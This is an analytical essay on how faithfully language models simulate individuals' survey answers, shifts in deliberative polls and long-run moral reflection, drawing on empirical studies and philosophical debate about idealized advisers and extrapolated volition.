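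The data a model is given about a person can be too remote from what a test measures, even when the test is familiar. Personality questionnaires like the one Di Cursi and colleagues used appear all over the internet, but their models had only people's Facebook posts to go on. Given a person's posts, the models were not consistently more accurate than they were without them, or than guesses based on the general population's scores, and adding more posts did not reliably reduce the error.

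The researchers then gave the models the person's true trait scores instead of posts. GPT-4 turned these scores into consistent questionnaire answers, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism. It could therefore play a given personality to some degree, and had more trouble working out the personality from someone's posts. All four models are old as of late 2026, so this is weaker evidence about current ones.

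The other distance in premise 1 is from the training data, and SocSci210 allows a simple test of it. Its creators fine-tuned a model on people's answers in 170 of the experiments and held back the other 40. Ahn and colleagues scored two versions of this model. The first explained 7.6% of people's deviations in the experiments it had trained on, but 0.7% in the new ones. The second fell from 3.7% to 1.8%. A model without this training scored 1.5% and 1.8% on the same two sets, so the new experiments were not inherently harder. Almost nothing the fine-tuned models had learned about telling people apart carried over to new experiments.

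Fine-tuning also failed to improve predictions on new questions in the mega-study. Training GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier survey answers cut its recovery of the person-by-item signal from 4.3% of the variance in deviations to 1.7%. In Twin-2K-500, a fine-tuned model's recovery fell from 5.7% to 0.5%. By contrast, Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on other participants' answers to the same GSS questions they later tested, and its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%. Fine-tuning seems to help when the training data include the tested questions, but it may worsen predictions on other questions.

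A smaller result from the mega-study suggests that testing simulations only on familiar questions can also make them seem more humanlike than they are. People tend to keep whichever option was preselected for them. The simulations showed this tendency strongly in a classic published experiment but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues think the models had probably learned the published result from their training text.

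### Average effects on new experiments

The strongest evidence against a general loss of fidelity concerns groups. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans. In a typical experiment, some participants read a persuasive message, others do not, and the difference between their average answers is the treatment effect. The researchers described hypothetical participants to GPT-4, had it answer under each condition, and compared the averages in the same way.

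Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data, so memory of published results does not explain the match. *Nature* published a later version in 2026, with 469 effects and almost 120,000 participants. It adds a collection of 15 very large studies, where the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

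This is compatible with the mega-study, because the same kind of model can predict new experiments well and individual people badly. The formula from the previous section shows why. In the treated group, a person's simulated answer is *m*₁ + *sD*, where *m*₁ is the default answer to the question after reading the message. In the other group it is *m*₀ + *sD*. Random assignment makes the average of *D* nearly the same in both groups, so the terms containing *s* nearly cancel when a researcher subtracts one group's average answer from the other's. The simulated effect is therefore about *m*₁ − *m*₀. If the message shifts the default answer as much as it shifts the average person's answer, the predicted effect will be right even when retention is zero and every simulated person in a group gives the same answer.

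Park and colleagues' five experiments support this. Simulations built from a short paragraph that each person wrote about themselves predicted people's GSS answers no better than guessing the most common answer. Yet the experimental effects they produced correlated with the real ones at over 0.9, about as well as the effects from simulations built from the full interviews. Five experiments are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but accuracy about individuals evidently wasn't what made it high.

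How an effect changes with circumstances is harder to predict than its average size. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) describes a replication of 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another.

Correlation also doesn't measure whether predicted effects are the right size, since doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged. Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the *Nature* paper that GPT-4's predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the simulations with the richest data overstated effects by a median factor of 4.9. A model can therefore be useful for choosing between two messages but poor at predicting how much either would affect people.

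Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, asked whether a simulation that closely matches people's answers also predicts how an intervention will change them. Their main dataset covered 59,508 people in 62 countries and 11 interventions meant to influence beliefs and behavior about climate change. Three small language models predicted individual answers with average errors of 24 to 26 points out of 100, nearly matching the 23 to 24 points for ordinary regressions trained on real data. But their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. Across countries, the two kinds of error were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.10).

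When Li and Ji showed the models sample answers from similar people, the models' answers came closer to individuals' answers overall, but their errors on treatment effects grew in eight of nine cases. For one model, the error on pro-environmental action rose from 8.4 points to 44.2.

Part of the problem was that the simulations overstated how closely people's actions match their beliefs. Climate belief and action correlated at 0.11 among the human participants but at 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulations. The simulated correlation rose to 0.75 when the prompt told the model to reason from a psychological theory connecting values to behavior. When Li and Ji rewrote some interventions to argue the opposite, the predicted beliefs generally shifted in the expected direction, but the predicted actions followed no consistent pattern.

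Ideal reflection is itself a kind of intervention, so these results suggest that a simulation's close match to Ana's present answers is weak evidence that it can predict how reflection would change those answers. Studies of people who actually change their minds test this more directly.

The *Nature* paper's results offer some hope for simulating humanity as a whole, because the average of everyone's endpoints does not depend on retention if the default is right. They offer little hope for simulating Ana. Even the hope for simulating humanity assumes that a model can predict the average effect of centuries of argument from experience with survey experiments, in which the treatment is often a few paragraphs of text.

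### Why the results do not form a curve

Most of the drop from 88% for Twin-2K-500 to 0.197 for the mega-study comes from switching measures. When Ahn and colleagues applied one measure to both datasets, the simulations explained 5.3% of people's deviations in Twin-2K-500, the original survey, and 4.4% in the mega-study, which consisted of entirely new studies.

This does not show that distance from the data is harmless, because the simulations may have been far from their data in both cases. Many of the Twin-2K-500 test questions came from experiments on judgment and decision-making, and someone's personality scores are little help in predicting answers to those, even though both are part of the same survey. The two figures also come from different models, GPT-4.1-mini for the survey and GPT-4.1 for the new studies.

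The comparison with the German panel has the opposite weakness. It uses the same measures as the mega-study, but the panel's questions cover jobs, families and household equipment, where one answer can often be predicted from another. The correlation is three times as high as in the mega-study, and some of that difference must come from the subject matter. The studies also differ in country, model and amount of tuning.

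Subject matter also affects fidelity within studies. In the mega-study, correlations were lower on political questions and on questions where one answer is more socially respectable than the others. Contested moral questions often have both features. *SimBench*, which tests predictions about groups on 20 datasets, also found large differences between tasks. The best model scored 40.8, where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than treating every answer as equally likely. Giving models more time to reason did not raise the scores. If some subjects are harder to simulate, and a set of distant questions contains more of them, the lower fidelity on that set will look like decay with distance.

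The comparisons within single studies avoid many of these problems, and they mostly favor premise 1. But each provides only two points, near and far, with no measured distance between them, so the slower, exponential and faster curves can all fit them. To find the curve's shape, a researcher would have to rank the questions by distance before seeing any answers, then use the same people, model and measure at every step.

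The studies show that fidelity to individuals can be low even on questions that don't involve ideal reflection. The retention of roughly 0.13 calculated earlier was for the mega-study, whose questions concerned everyday matters that people could answer in a few minutes. Park and colleagues' higher figures suggest that interviews and newer models can do much better on attitudes, and running the mega-study's questions through Claude Opus 5.5 would show how much of that improvement carries over to new questions. But to keep most of Ana's deviation at her reflective endpoint, a simulation would have to do better there than GPT-4.1 did at predicting whether people would share a news article.

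## Tests of whether models can simulate a change of mind

The closest available tests of whether a model can predict the effects of reflection compare simulated people with real people who spent a few days studying and discussing a question.

### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what citizens would think if they had the chance to consider an issue properly. Organizers survey a random sample of people and give them balanced briefing materials. Participants then discuss the issues in small moderated groups, hear from experts who disagree with one another, and answer the same survey again. This meets Yudkowsky's conditions to a small degree, since by the end participants know more, have had longer to think, and have done some of their thinking together.

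America in One Room, held in 2019, brought together 526 registered voters to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) used this event to test five language models. For each participant, they gave a model 13 facts, such as party, age, income and state, and asked it to answer survey questions as that person. They then repeated the questions with briefing materials in the prompt. The model was not shown its first answers, just as the participants were not shown theirs.

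The full test had 72 questions, each answered on a scale from 0 to 10. The models made their clearest errors on five questions about the opposing party. In these, participants rated statements such as "They are not thinking clearly," so a negative shift generally means less hostility.

| | Number of people | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | 526 | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | 526 | +0.50 |
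| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 526 | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | +0.02 |

The real participants became less hostile, but GPT-5.1's simulated people became more hostile, whichever party they belonged to. DeepSeek's hardly changed. Those simulated by Gemini, Claude and Llama became less hostile, but by five to seven times too much. Wali and Tayyab trust the direction of these changes more than the size of the overshoots, because it is hard to tell from 13 facts how persuadable a person is. Gemini, Claude and Llama also simulated fewer people, on 20 questions each.

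There is another reason to distrust the sizes. On one of the five questions, a higher score is friendlier, because it asks whether the other side has good reasons for its views. Participants moved up by 1.01 points on it, and the published average counts this as added hostility. Reversing the sign of that question changes the real shift from −0.21 to −0.62, Gemini's to −1.31 and GPT-5.1's to +0.53. Gemini then overshoots by a factor of about two instead of six, but GPT-5.1 still moves the wrong way. (Wali and Tayyab list shifts question by question only for these two models, so Claude and Llama can't be corrected in the same way.)

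A control experiment makes the shifts even harder to interpret. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the political briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, the simulated people shifted by −0.75 with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. By the original scoring, these articles moved them more than three times as far as days of deliberation moved real people. Wali and Tayyab conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's reversal, which seems right. But the experiment also suggests that much of a before-and-after difference can come from putting any text before the question. Relative to the irrelevant articles, the briefing moved the simulated people by +1.25 with GPT-5.1 and −0.61 with Gemini.

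Wali and Tayyab argue that the models conform to their own stereotypes of partisans instead of reasoning from the briefing. This explanation fits GPT-5.1, whose partisans grew more critical of the other party and less critical of their own when the questions named the parties. It fits Gemini less well, because Gemini's partisans grew more critical of their own party, and naming the opposing party shrank their shift toward it from −1.36 to −0.34.

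The models did better on policy. Across 47 questions, GPT-5.1's average shift was within 0.04 points of the real one. But upward and downward errors can cancel in an average, and GPT-5.1 shifted in the wrong direction on 12 of the questions.

A simulation of Ana has to predict how her own answers would change, so even a perfect prediction of the average change would not be enough. The real participants' answers about the opposing party changed by about two points on average, but in both directions, so the net shift was small. Some of that change is ordinary inconsistency, but *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of three large deliberative polls, found that participants change places relative to one another instead of shifting together. When a participant and GPT-5.1's simulation of that participant both moved, they moved in opposite directions 52.6% of the time on average, which is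 about what chance would produce.

### Drift in simulated debates

An earlier experiment suggests which way simulated people's views move when they change their minds. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had a model write life stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democratic agents, then had the agents debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Another agent, told only "You are an American," represented the model's default. After each round, every agent privately rated how serious the problem was.

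The default agent kept its position, and the partisan agents moved toward it. It leaned toward the Democrats on three of the four topics, and on those the Republican agents moved the most. The partisan agents drifted in the same direction in debates without the default agent, so its arguments can't have caused the shift.

Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed the model's default by fine-tuning Mistral 7B, a small model, on 2,000 answers it had written while playing a Republican. When they reran the debates with the original life stories, all the agents had moved toward Republican positions. Training on answers written as a Democrat had the opposite effect. This is unusually direct evidence for premise 3, because changing the model's prior shifted the simulated people's positions.

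The experiment also suggests a way to measure retention. If *X* is the person's true answer, the earlier formula *m* + *sD* can be rewritten as

(1 − *s*)*m* + *sX*

so moving the default by ten points should move the simulated answer by 10 × (1 − *s*). If the answer moves by nine points, *s* is about 0.1. A researcher could do this for a simulated endpoint without knowing the person's real endpoint. The result would be reliable only if the fine-tuning changed nothing except the default, and a simulation that resisted the change might still be a caricature of the person.

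The models in this study are now old, and no real people debated the same topics in the same format. Taubenfeld and colleagues instead compared their agents with people in other research. Like-minded agents became more moderate, whereas like-minded groups of people became more extreme. This contrast does not always hold, since like-minded agents in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, which used newer models, intensified one another's views on some topics.

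### Whether simulated people respond to one another

Jang and colleagues used a similar debate format with six newer models in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. They started with 640 profiles of fictional Korean citizens. Each simulated citizen privately chose between two positions on policy questions, such as whether to put environmental protection or economic growth first. Groups of six then debated for three rounds, and the researchers polled them privately after each round.

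Most of these tests used the model GPT-6-sol. Groups that began evenly split usually ended with a clear majority. On six of seven questions, groups ended in nearly the same place whether they started evenly split or unanimous for either side. In the most extreme case, with a related model, GPT-6-luna, groups that started unanimously for one education policy all ended unanimously for the other.

Real deliberation can also produce agreement, so Jang and colleagues tested whether the agents were persuading one another by rerunning the debates with each agent able to see only its own earlier remarks. On average, the groups ended with almost the same split as in the original debates. For five of the six models, the difference was less than half an agent in a group of six. Individual groups differed somewhat more, mainly on the one question that divided the simulated citizens from the start. In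 real deliberative polls, *Beyond Polarization* found that the support people voiced for a position during the discussion strongly predicted how opinions then changed.

The transcripts didn't show this problem. When two other AI models rated the debates, groups in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well as groups in which about half the members did, on every measure except concern for the common good. A thoughtful-looking transcript of Ana's reflection would therefore be poor evidence that its arguments had changed the simulation's view.

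The number of agents that changed sides also depended heavily on a detail of the prompt. Between 40% and 49% changed sides over three rounds, depending on the model. Adding one line to the first round's prompt, restating the side the agent had chosen, reduced this to between 0% and 15%. Suppose Ana doubts that insects' interests matter. A simulation of her might keep that doubt through any number of arguments if the prompt restated it, and might well drop it otherwise. The difference would come from how the prompt was written and wouldn't show how firmly Ana holds her view.

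The groups did not always drift toward the answer the model gives as itself. One question was whether climate policy should first adapt to floods and heat waves or expand renewable energy. GPT-6-sol chose adaptation 1% of the time when given no profile, while the simulated citizens chose it 97% of the time. Groups that began evenly split ended almost unanimously in favor of adaptation. In the Korean survey that supplied the question, 70% of real people chose it. On a question about climate technology, the groups again moved away from the model's own answer and toward the majority view of the simulated citizens. In these cases a stereotype of the population replaced the individual, so premise 3 holds only if "the model's prior" includes its assumptions about groups of people. A simulation of Ana could replace her views with those the model attributes to a typical nurse, without coming to agree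 with the model's assistant persona.

### The Shin-Kori panel

Unlike those Korean questions, the 2017 Shin-Kori poll came with a real deliberation for comparison. Jang and colleagues used the records of 498 respondents to its first survey, chosen to match the real panel in initial opinion, sex and age. They gave each agent one person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the poll's question, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again and then debated in groups of six.

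The table shows what percentage of those who chose a side favored resuming construction of the reactors. The last column gives the results when the agents saw only their own remarks.

| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
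| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

The real panel favored resuming throughout, but all six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting. The simulated panels' results also converged, from a spread of 60 points at the start to less than 19 at the end, so anyone who ran all six might have taken their agreement as confirmation.

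The real percentages stayed stable even though the undecided share of the panel fell from 36% to 3%. Support for resuming therefore rose from about 37% to 57% of the whole panel, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. When the agents could answer "undecided", between 11% and 67% of them did so at first and between 0% and 27% after the debate. Most of the models simulated people making up their minds, but they got the balance between the sides wrong.

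The models were better at describing people's initial views. When two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points before the deliberation, the agents ranked them correctly in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons, depending on the model. A model can evidently identify which groups favor nuclear power without being able to predict what the public will decide about it after deliberating.

All six models correctly identified the panel's recommendation when asked directly, so the outcome was in their training data. Jang and colleagues repeated the test with invented names for the plant and nearby places, in case this knowledge was distorting the results. No model came more than two points closer to the real panel, and GPT-6-luna's final support for resuming dropped from 45% to 19%, although the names should have made no difference to the merits of the case.

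In a final test, agents read an argument against their current position, and only its stated source varied. GPT-6-sol's agents switched sides 93% of the time when the prompt presented the argument as their own previous remark, 75% when it named no source, 34% when it credited an expert and 18% when it credited another participant. The other models' agents also switched most often when the argument was presented as their own. Nobody ran this test on the real panel, but an agent that discounts other participants this heavily is a poor substitute for a person in a process that depends on participants listening to each other.

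### Predicting moral change over centuries

Moral views also change over generations, not just over the days of a deliberative poll. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an AI system can anticipate this slower change. The researchers took historical texts dating from 1221 to 2022 and further trained two sizes of a modern model, Llama 3, on the texts of each century. This produced 18 models, which stood in for people from nine centuries. The researchers then used a moral questionnaire to place each model's values on 19 scales.

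In the prediction task, a system learns the preferences of a stand-in for each century in turn and tries at each step to approximate the values of later centuries. A perfect score is 45. The researchers compared methods that adopt the latest century's preferences with methods that project the trend forward. They combined each with two standard ways of training a model on preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO).

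| Best score out of 45 | With RLHF | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting current preferences | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Projecting the trend | 29.5 | 31.3 |

Projection helped with RLHF but not with DPO, and a method that made no forecast scored highest. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. The scores are also hard to interpret because the stand-ins gave similar answers to some kinds of moral questions in every century, and a system that predicts no change scores well on those questions.

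The more serious problem is that the test compares one model's values with another's. The researchers acknowledge that their stand-ins reflect historical trends in values only to a limited degree. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before any medieval text, and probably kept much of what it had learned.

Newer models avoid this problem because they are trained only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one whose training text stops in that year, and suggests using such models for retrospective forecasting, in which a model predicts events that happened after its training text ends. A researcher could ask one how moral opinion would develop and compare its answer with what happened. This would be a harder version of forecasting survey trends. However, *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for historical role-play, warns that a model trained on old text may still have difficulty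 representing any specific viewpoint from the period. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) add in *Time Machine Experiments* that talking to such a model does not establish what people of the time believed. They used Talkie, a model trained on English text from before 1930, to study people living today.

*ProgressGym* raised the concern that AI could entrench present-day values. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) studied this and found that feedback between people and language models can reduce the diversity of ideas, but it did not test whether a model can predict moral change.

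Even with perfect stand-ins, projecting trends has a limit that Qiu and colleagues point out. A trend can show an existing concern growing stronger or weaker, but it is much less clear how it could reveal a moral concept that nobody has thought of yet, and Ana's endpoint might depend on one. Historical changes in people's values also have causes other than reflection, such as wars, wages and religious upheavals, so a system that predicted history well might still predict Ana's endpoint badly.

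### What the failures imply for ideal reflection

A few days of deliberation changes a person far less than ideal reflection would. If models can't predict the smaller change, there is little reason to trust their predictions of the larger one. Their failure is stronger evidence against simulations of ideal reflection if the models lacked the ability to do the task than if the researchers gave them too little information.

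Wali and Tayyab supplied only 13 facts about each person, and Jang and colleagues supplied only five for each Shin-Kori agent. Interviews improved Park and colleagues' predictions of attitudes, so they might also help a model predict who will change their mind. The lack of information could explain why GPT-5.1's predictions about individuals were about as accurate as chance.

Thin profiles explain errors in the average shift less well. Predicting an average shift hardly depends on retention, as with the survey experiments that Hewitt and colleagues studied. A model could predict the shift correctly from how deliberation affects people in general, with almost no information about each participant. GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction on the opposing party, and most of the Shin-Kori simulations moved away from resuming construction when the panel did not. These errors seem to come from how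 the models predict people will respond, so adding an interview with each participant might not correct them.

The experiments gave people and models different treatments, though. The voters in America in One Room met their political opponents, which may have softened their views more than the reading did. The simulated voters had only the briefing. When Wali and Tayyab added a simulated group discussion, GPT-5.1's shift fell from +0.50 to +0.17, closer to the real one, but Gemini's overshoot nearly tripled. The Shin-Kori agents read two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each, while the real panel had study materials, expert presentations and a three-day session. It would be fairer to compare the models with people who only read the same text, but neither study included such a group.

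Both studies also turned off reasoning mode in the models that had one, so they could not work through a problem before replying. In the main America in One Room test, the models could answer only with a number. This matters for a proposal to simulate reflection, because a person who answered instantly would not be reflecting either.

It is less clear that more reasoning would make the simulations faithful. Wali and Tayyab had Gemini 2.0 Flash, which has no separate reasoning mode, write out its thinking before answering. This eliminated its shifts in the wrong direction, but it still overshot by a factor of 5.7 under the original scoring. Extra reasoning did not raise scores on *SimBench*, and in Shao's replays of group discussions it made agents agree even more often. Better reasoning may bring a model closer to the conclusion it rates most convincing, which may not be the one Ana would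 reach.

The evidence is therefore strong against quick simulations built from a few demographic facts, which developers would be most tempted to run by the million. It is weaker against simulations based on a long interview and given the full study materials and time to reason. These might do much better, but developers would first have to show this on a deliberation whose outcome is known.

Extrapolating from changes of mind over days to changes over centuries also assumes that longer changes are harder to predict. This is usually true, but someone who can't say how warm a cup of coffee will be in ten minutes can still say that it will be at room temperature tomorrow. If reflection always leads to the same conclusion, however it proceeds, a model might be able to predict that conclusion without being able to simulate how a weekend of debate would change someone's views.

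## Whether ideal reflection is the most distant target, and whether the prior could be right

Premise 2 is that the reflective endpoint is very far from both the conditioning data and the training data. This treats distance as a single quantity, but a question can be far from that data in several ways, and the studies so far have tested only some of them.

### Five components of distance

A question about Ana's endpoint may differ from her interview and survey in its subject, what she knows when she answers, what kind of person she has become, and who she has been thinking with. There may also be no record of anyone in that position answering it. The table compares three tasks on each of these points.

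| | Withheld survey question | Deliberative poll | Reflective endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Similar to ones the person has answered | Asked before and after | Possibly one that nobody has thought of yet |
| New information | None | Briefings and expert talks | All relevant facts and arguments |
| Change of character | None | Little | Whatever full understanding requires |
| Company | Unchanged | Small groups for a few days | Possibly everyone, for centuries |
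| Record of the outcome | The person's own answer | The participants' answers | None, for anyone |

Ideal reflection is extreme in every row. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people underestimate how much "full information" would change someone. No human brain could hold it all, so Carlsmith imagines an idealized self with a brain the size of a galaxy. This self wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that compute something the original Carlsmith has no concept for. The new information has also changed its character, so the components are not independent.

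The factors in the first four rows make prediction harder, but the factor in the last row, the absence of any recorded outcome, means that nobody can train a model on examples or measure its errors.

Even so, some targets are more distant than Ana's endpoint. Carlsmith also asks what an ant would value if it had full information, which is surely further away because an ant has no moral views to start from. But the objection requires only that retention at Ana's endpoint be below 1/2, so that the default supplies most of the answer.

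Moderate losses could add up to this. Suppose that each of the first four changes alone would leave retention at 0.8, and that each adds independent noise. Each noise variance is then *T*²/4, so the four sum to *T*² and retention is 1/2. If each change instead removes a fifth of the remaining retention, the result is 0.41. In both cases, overall retention is lower than it would be with only the worst change. Retention was roughly 0.13 in the mega-study, where little had changed except the questions, so the other changes hardly matter for simulations of that kind. Interviews and newer models may raise that figure a good deal, but developers would then have to show that the gain persists under the other changes.

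### What models can learn from recorded reflection

The endpoint of reflection may still be easier to predict than the table suggests. Nobody has recorded a completed reflection, but people have recorded a great many partial ones. In philosophy papers, sermons, court opinions, memoirs and internet arguments, people respond to moral arguments and sometimes change their minds. A model trained on these texts has encountered most of the kinds of steps involved in reflection.

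In one of Carlsmith's examples, a woman called Cindy thinks people should try to raise average well-being, but she would switch to raising total well-being if she learned more about the strange implications of her view. Philosophers have written about those implications at length, so a model could predict Cindy's change of mind without extrapolating very far.

The commenter under *Alignment* who used the fusion plant example drew a similar distinction. A language model should do well when asked to prove that there are infinitely many primes, because the internet contains many correct versions of the proof, but badly when asked for something that nobody yet knows how to make. Much moral reflection falls between the two. A model's training data probably includes the main arguments about whether insects can suffer, but not what a particular retired nurse thinks of them.

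The written record is also a biased sample of how people respond to arguments. Someone who is persuaded to leave a church or give up meat may write a book about it, but someone who hears the same argument and isn't moved usually writes nothing. A model trained on text therefore probably learns which arguments exist much better than it learns how often they work, or on whom. This would fit the results from America in One Room, where GPT-5.1 predicted the average shift on policy almost exactly but did no better than chance on which way individuals would move.

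Recorded reflection is also far from ideal. People in real arguments get tired, protect their reputations and stop when they have other things to do. A simulation that imitated them closely would reproduce these habits, and there are no examples of someone reasoning without any of them.

### The comparison with mathematics

A model can reach a correct conclusion that nobody has written down, without imitating recorded reasoning or falling back on its default. In 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that mathematicians had long failed to settle, so those proofs can't have been in the training data. This refutes the simplest version of the objection, which would treat the lack of recorded endpoints as decisive by itself.

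Mathematics is an unusually favorable case, though, because a computer can check every line of a formal proof. Developers can reward a model for correct proofs during training, and a model can fail at a problem a thousand times without misleading anyone. No program can check which of a model's proposed conclusions Ana would reach after ideal reflection. Developers could reward the conclusion they found most convincing, but that would train the model to match their own judgment.

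A comment under a post by the LessWrong user crazy88 and a co-author makes a related point about chess. A programmer can't write software that makes "good moves" until someone defines winning in terms a computer can test. The comment presents coherent extrapolated volition as an attempt to do the same for ethics. The AI would model how a person makes decisions, replace the person's false beliefs with its own knowledge, and run the model again. This gives the right result for someone about to drink bleach, thinking it is water. But if a program extrapolated Ana badly, there would be no sign of failure comparable to a chess program losing games.

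Parts of moral reflection can be checked almost as strictly as a proof. Carlsmith describes Giovanni, who thinks it would be wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit. Giovanni also thinks that people may buy such a suit even when donating the money could save a child far away, and he sees no moral difference between the two cases. A program could confirm that these three beliefs conflict, but not which one Giovanni would give up, because dropping any of them would resolve the conflict.

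A theorem is equally true for everyone, so a model can prove it while knowing nothing about anyone. For simulating a particular person's moral reflection, this difference matters even more than the lack of a checker. The proofs of 2026 are good evidence that a model could find moral arguments Ana has never heard and work out their implications, but not that it could tell which of two conflicting beliefs she would abandon. Without enough information about her, it would probably settle the conflict according to its prior.

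### Whether a person has one endpoint

All of this assumes that Ana's reflection has a single endpoint for a simulation to match. A long debate about idealized advisers gives reasons to doubt that assumption.

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues against the theory that what is good for people is what they would prefer if fully informed. According to the summary by crazy88 and the co-author, one of Sobel's objections is that the fully informed person changes over time. An idealized version of Ana at 30 might recommend a different life from an idealized version of Ana at 70. Picking one would be arbitrary, and it isn't clear how to weigh one against the other.

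Sobel also argued that people can judge some kinds of life only by living them, and that living one can leave a person unable to appreciate another. An adviser comparing them all would have to live each life, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life might be very different from living it, and the process might drive the adviser insane. An adviser who stayed sane might grow so used to perfection that they conclude the original, more limited person would be better off dead.

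Connie Rosati added two arguments, which Norlin (1995) set out in a review. One is that the adviser may not care about the same things as the person. To understand how much a tactless woman hurts her friends, her adviser would have to feel for them. If the woman herself doesn't, she may have no more reason to follow the adviser than someone who hates chocolate has to order the dessert that an imaginary chocolate lover would choose. The other is that a single adviser could not fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness, and that anyone adaptable enough to do so would have no personality left to make them prefer one to the other.

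Some of these arguments are weaker against a simulation than against a definition of what is good. Norlin notes that Rosati never shows that such an adviser is impossible, and that the arguments don't apply to an adviser who knows only as much as the person is capable of knowing. *Against utilitarianism*, which reconstructs Sobel's reasoning, concludes that the reasoning depends on the adviser never making a mistake, which no moral system can guarantee. In their post, crazy88 and a co-author add that extrapolation is meant to help an AI find out what someone values, not to define it, so it can be useful even if it is somewhat inaccurate.

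Rosati's first argument is harder to answer this way, because even a perfect simulation of Ana's endpoint might describe someone whose wishes have no authority over her. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the underlying intuition that the goals used to evaluate a person's life should not be completely alien to that person's own.

David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks value depends on our attitudes would idealize those attitudes at all. A passage quoted in the discussion of *Against utilitarianism* uses the example of a watch. Charging a watch's batteries before relying on it makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch displays. If the display determined the time, every reading would be correct and the batteries wouldn't matter. Enoch argued that improving someone's judgment likewise makes sense when there is an independent truth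 for the judgment to match, but theories that base value on our attitudes deny that there is one.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replied that such theories have their own reason to idealize, since people can want things that would not benefit them. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Enoch was not persuaded and responded with *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

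Carlsmith accepts that idealization can correct simple mistakes, such as this woman's, but doubts that it can do much more without someone choosing how to idealize. Suppose a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors turns most of its readers into egoists, and would do the same to an altruist who read it. The altruist would call this brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterward. Facts about the world don't settle whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel. The altruist's present attitudes may not settle it either, and it would be circular to ask what the altruist would choose after ideal reflection.

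The order of events may also matter. Carlsmith suggests that reading the same books in a different order could lead to very different values. One commenter collected objections under *Alignment*, including that people's mood when they first hear an argument could determine whether they come to trust it.

Suppose Ana would end up at 30 on the scale if she began by studying how simple insect brains are, and at 80 if she began with the history of people denying that others can suffer. Either way she would eventually read everything, and every step would be one she would really take. A perfect simulation could then return either number. If the prompt doesn't specify the order, the model's prior determines it, and therefore whether the result is 30 or 80, even if retention is 1 at every step.

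The model's influence would be harder to notice in this case than when retention is low. Low retention makes Ana's simulated endpoint resemble her neighbor's, so a researcher can detect it by comparing the two. But if the model had both of them read about insect brains first, their endpoints could remain far apart and still depend on a reading order that neither person chose. A researcher would find this out only by changing the order and running the simulations again.

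### Fidelity to the process, or to what the endpoints share

One response is that a simulation should be faithful to a process of reflection, whatever the result. Ana could choose the process in advance, including the reading order, and accept the outcome as hers if she would have taken every step herself. Arbital gives the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Each would object if programmers gave an AI the other's figure, but both could accept an AI that worked out the mass from evidence, especially before they knew its answer.

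The scientists can agree because they both expect the method to find the electron's actual mass. Ana may have no comparable reason to trust a method of moral reflection. Carlsmith points out that people can sensibly reject a method because of where it leads, for instance if it would make them give up something they cherish. A process that yields exactly one answer would also have to specify far more than a reading order, and Carlsmith doubts that most people's plans for their own reflection are nearly that definite. The model's prior would have to fill in whatever Ana left out. The simulation would still need high retention, because otherwise the steps would not be hers.

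crazy88 and the co-author consider combining the possible endpoints instead. Borrowing an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they imagine a parliament of simulated versions of one person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, who vote and trade with one another. No member has to live every life, so none needs amnesia. A comment on crazy88's post adds that the original 2004 proposal already meant to evaluate a spread of possibilities. However, someone has to choose the members, and the post concedes that if most paths led to insanity, choosing at random could produce "a vote by the mad".

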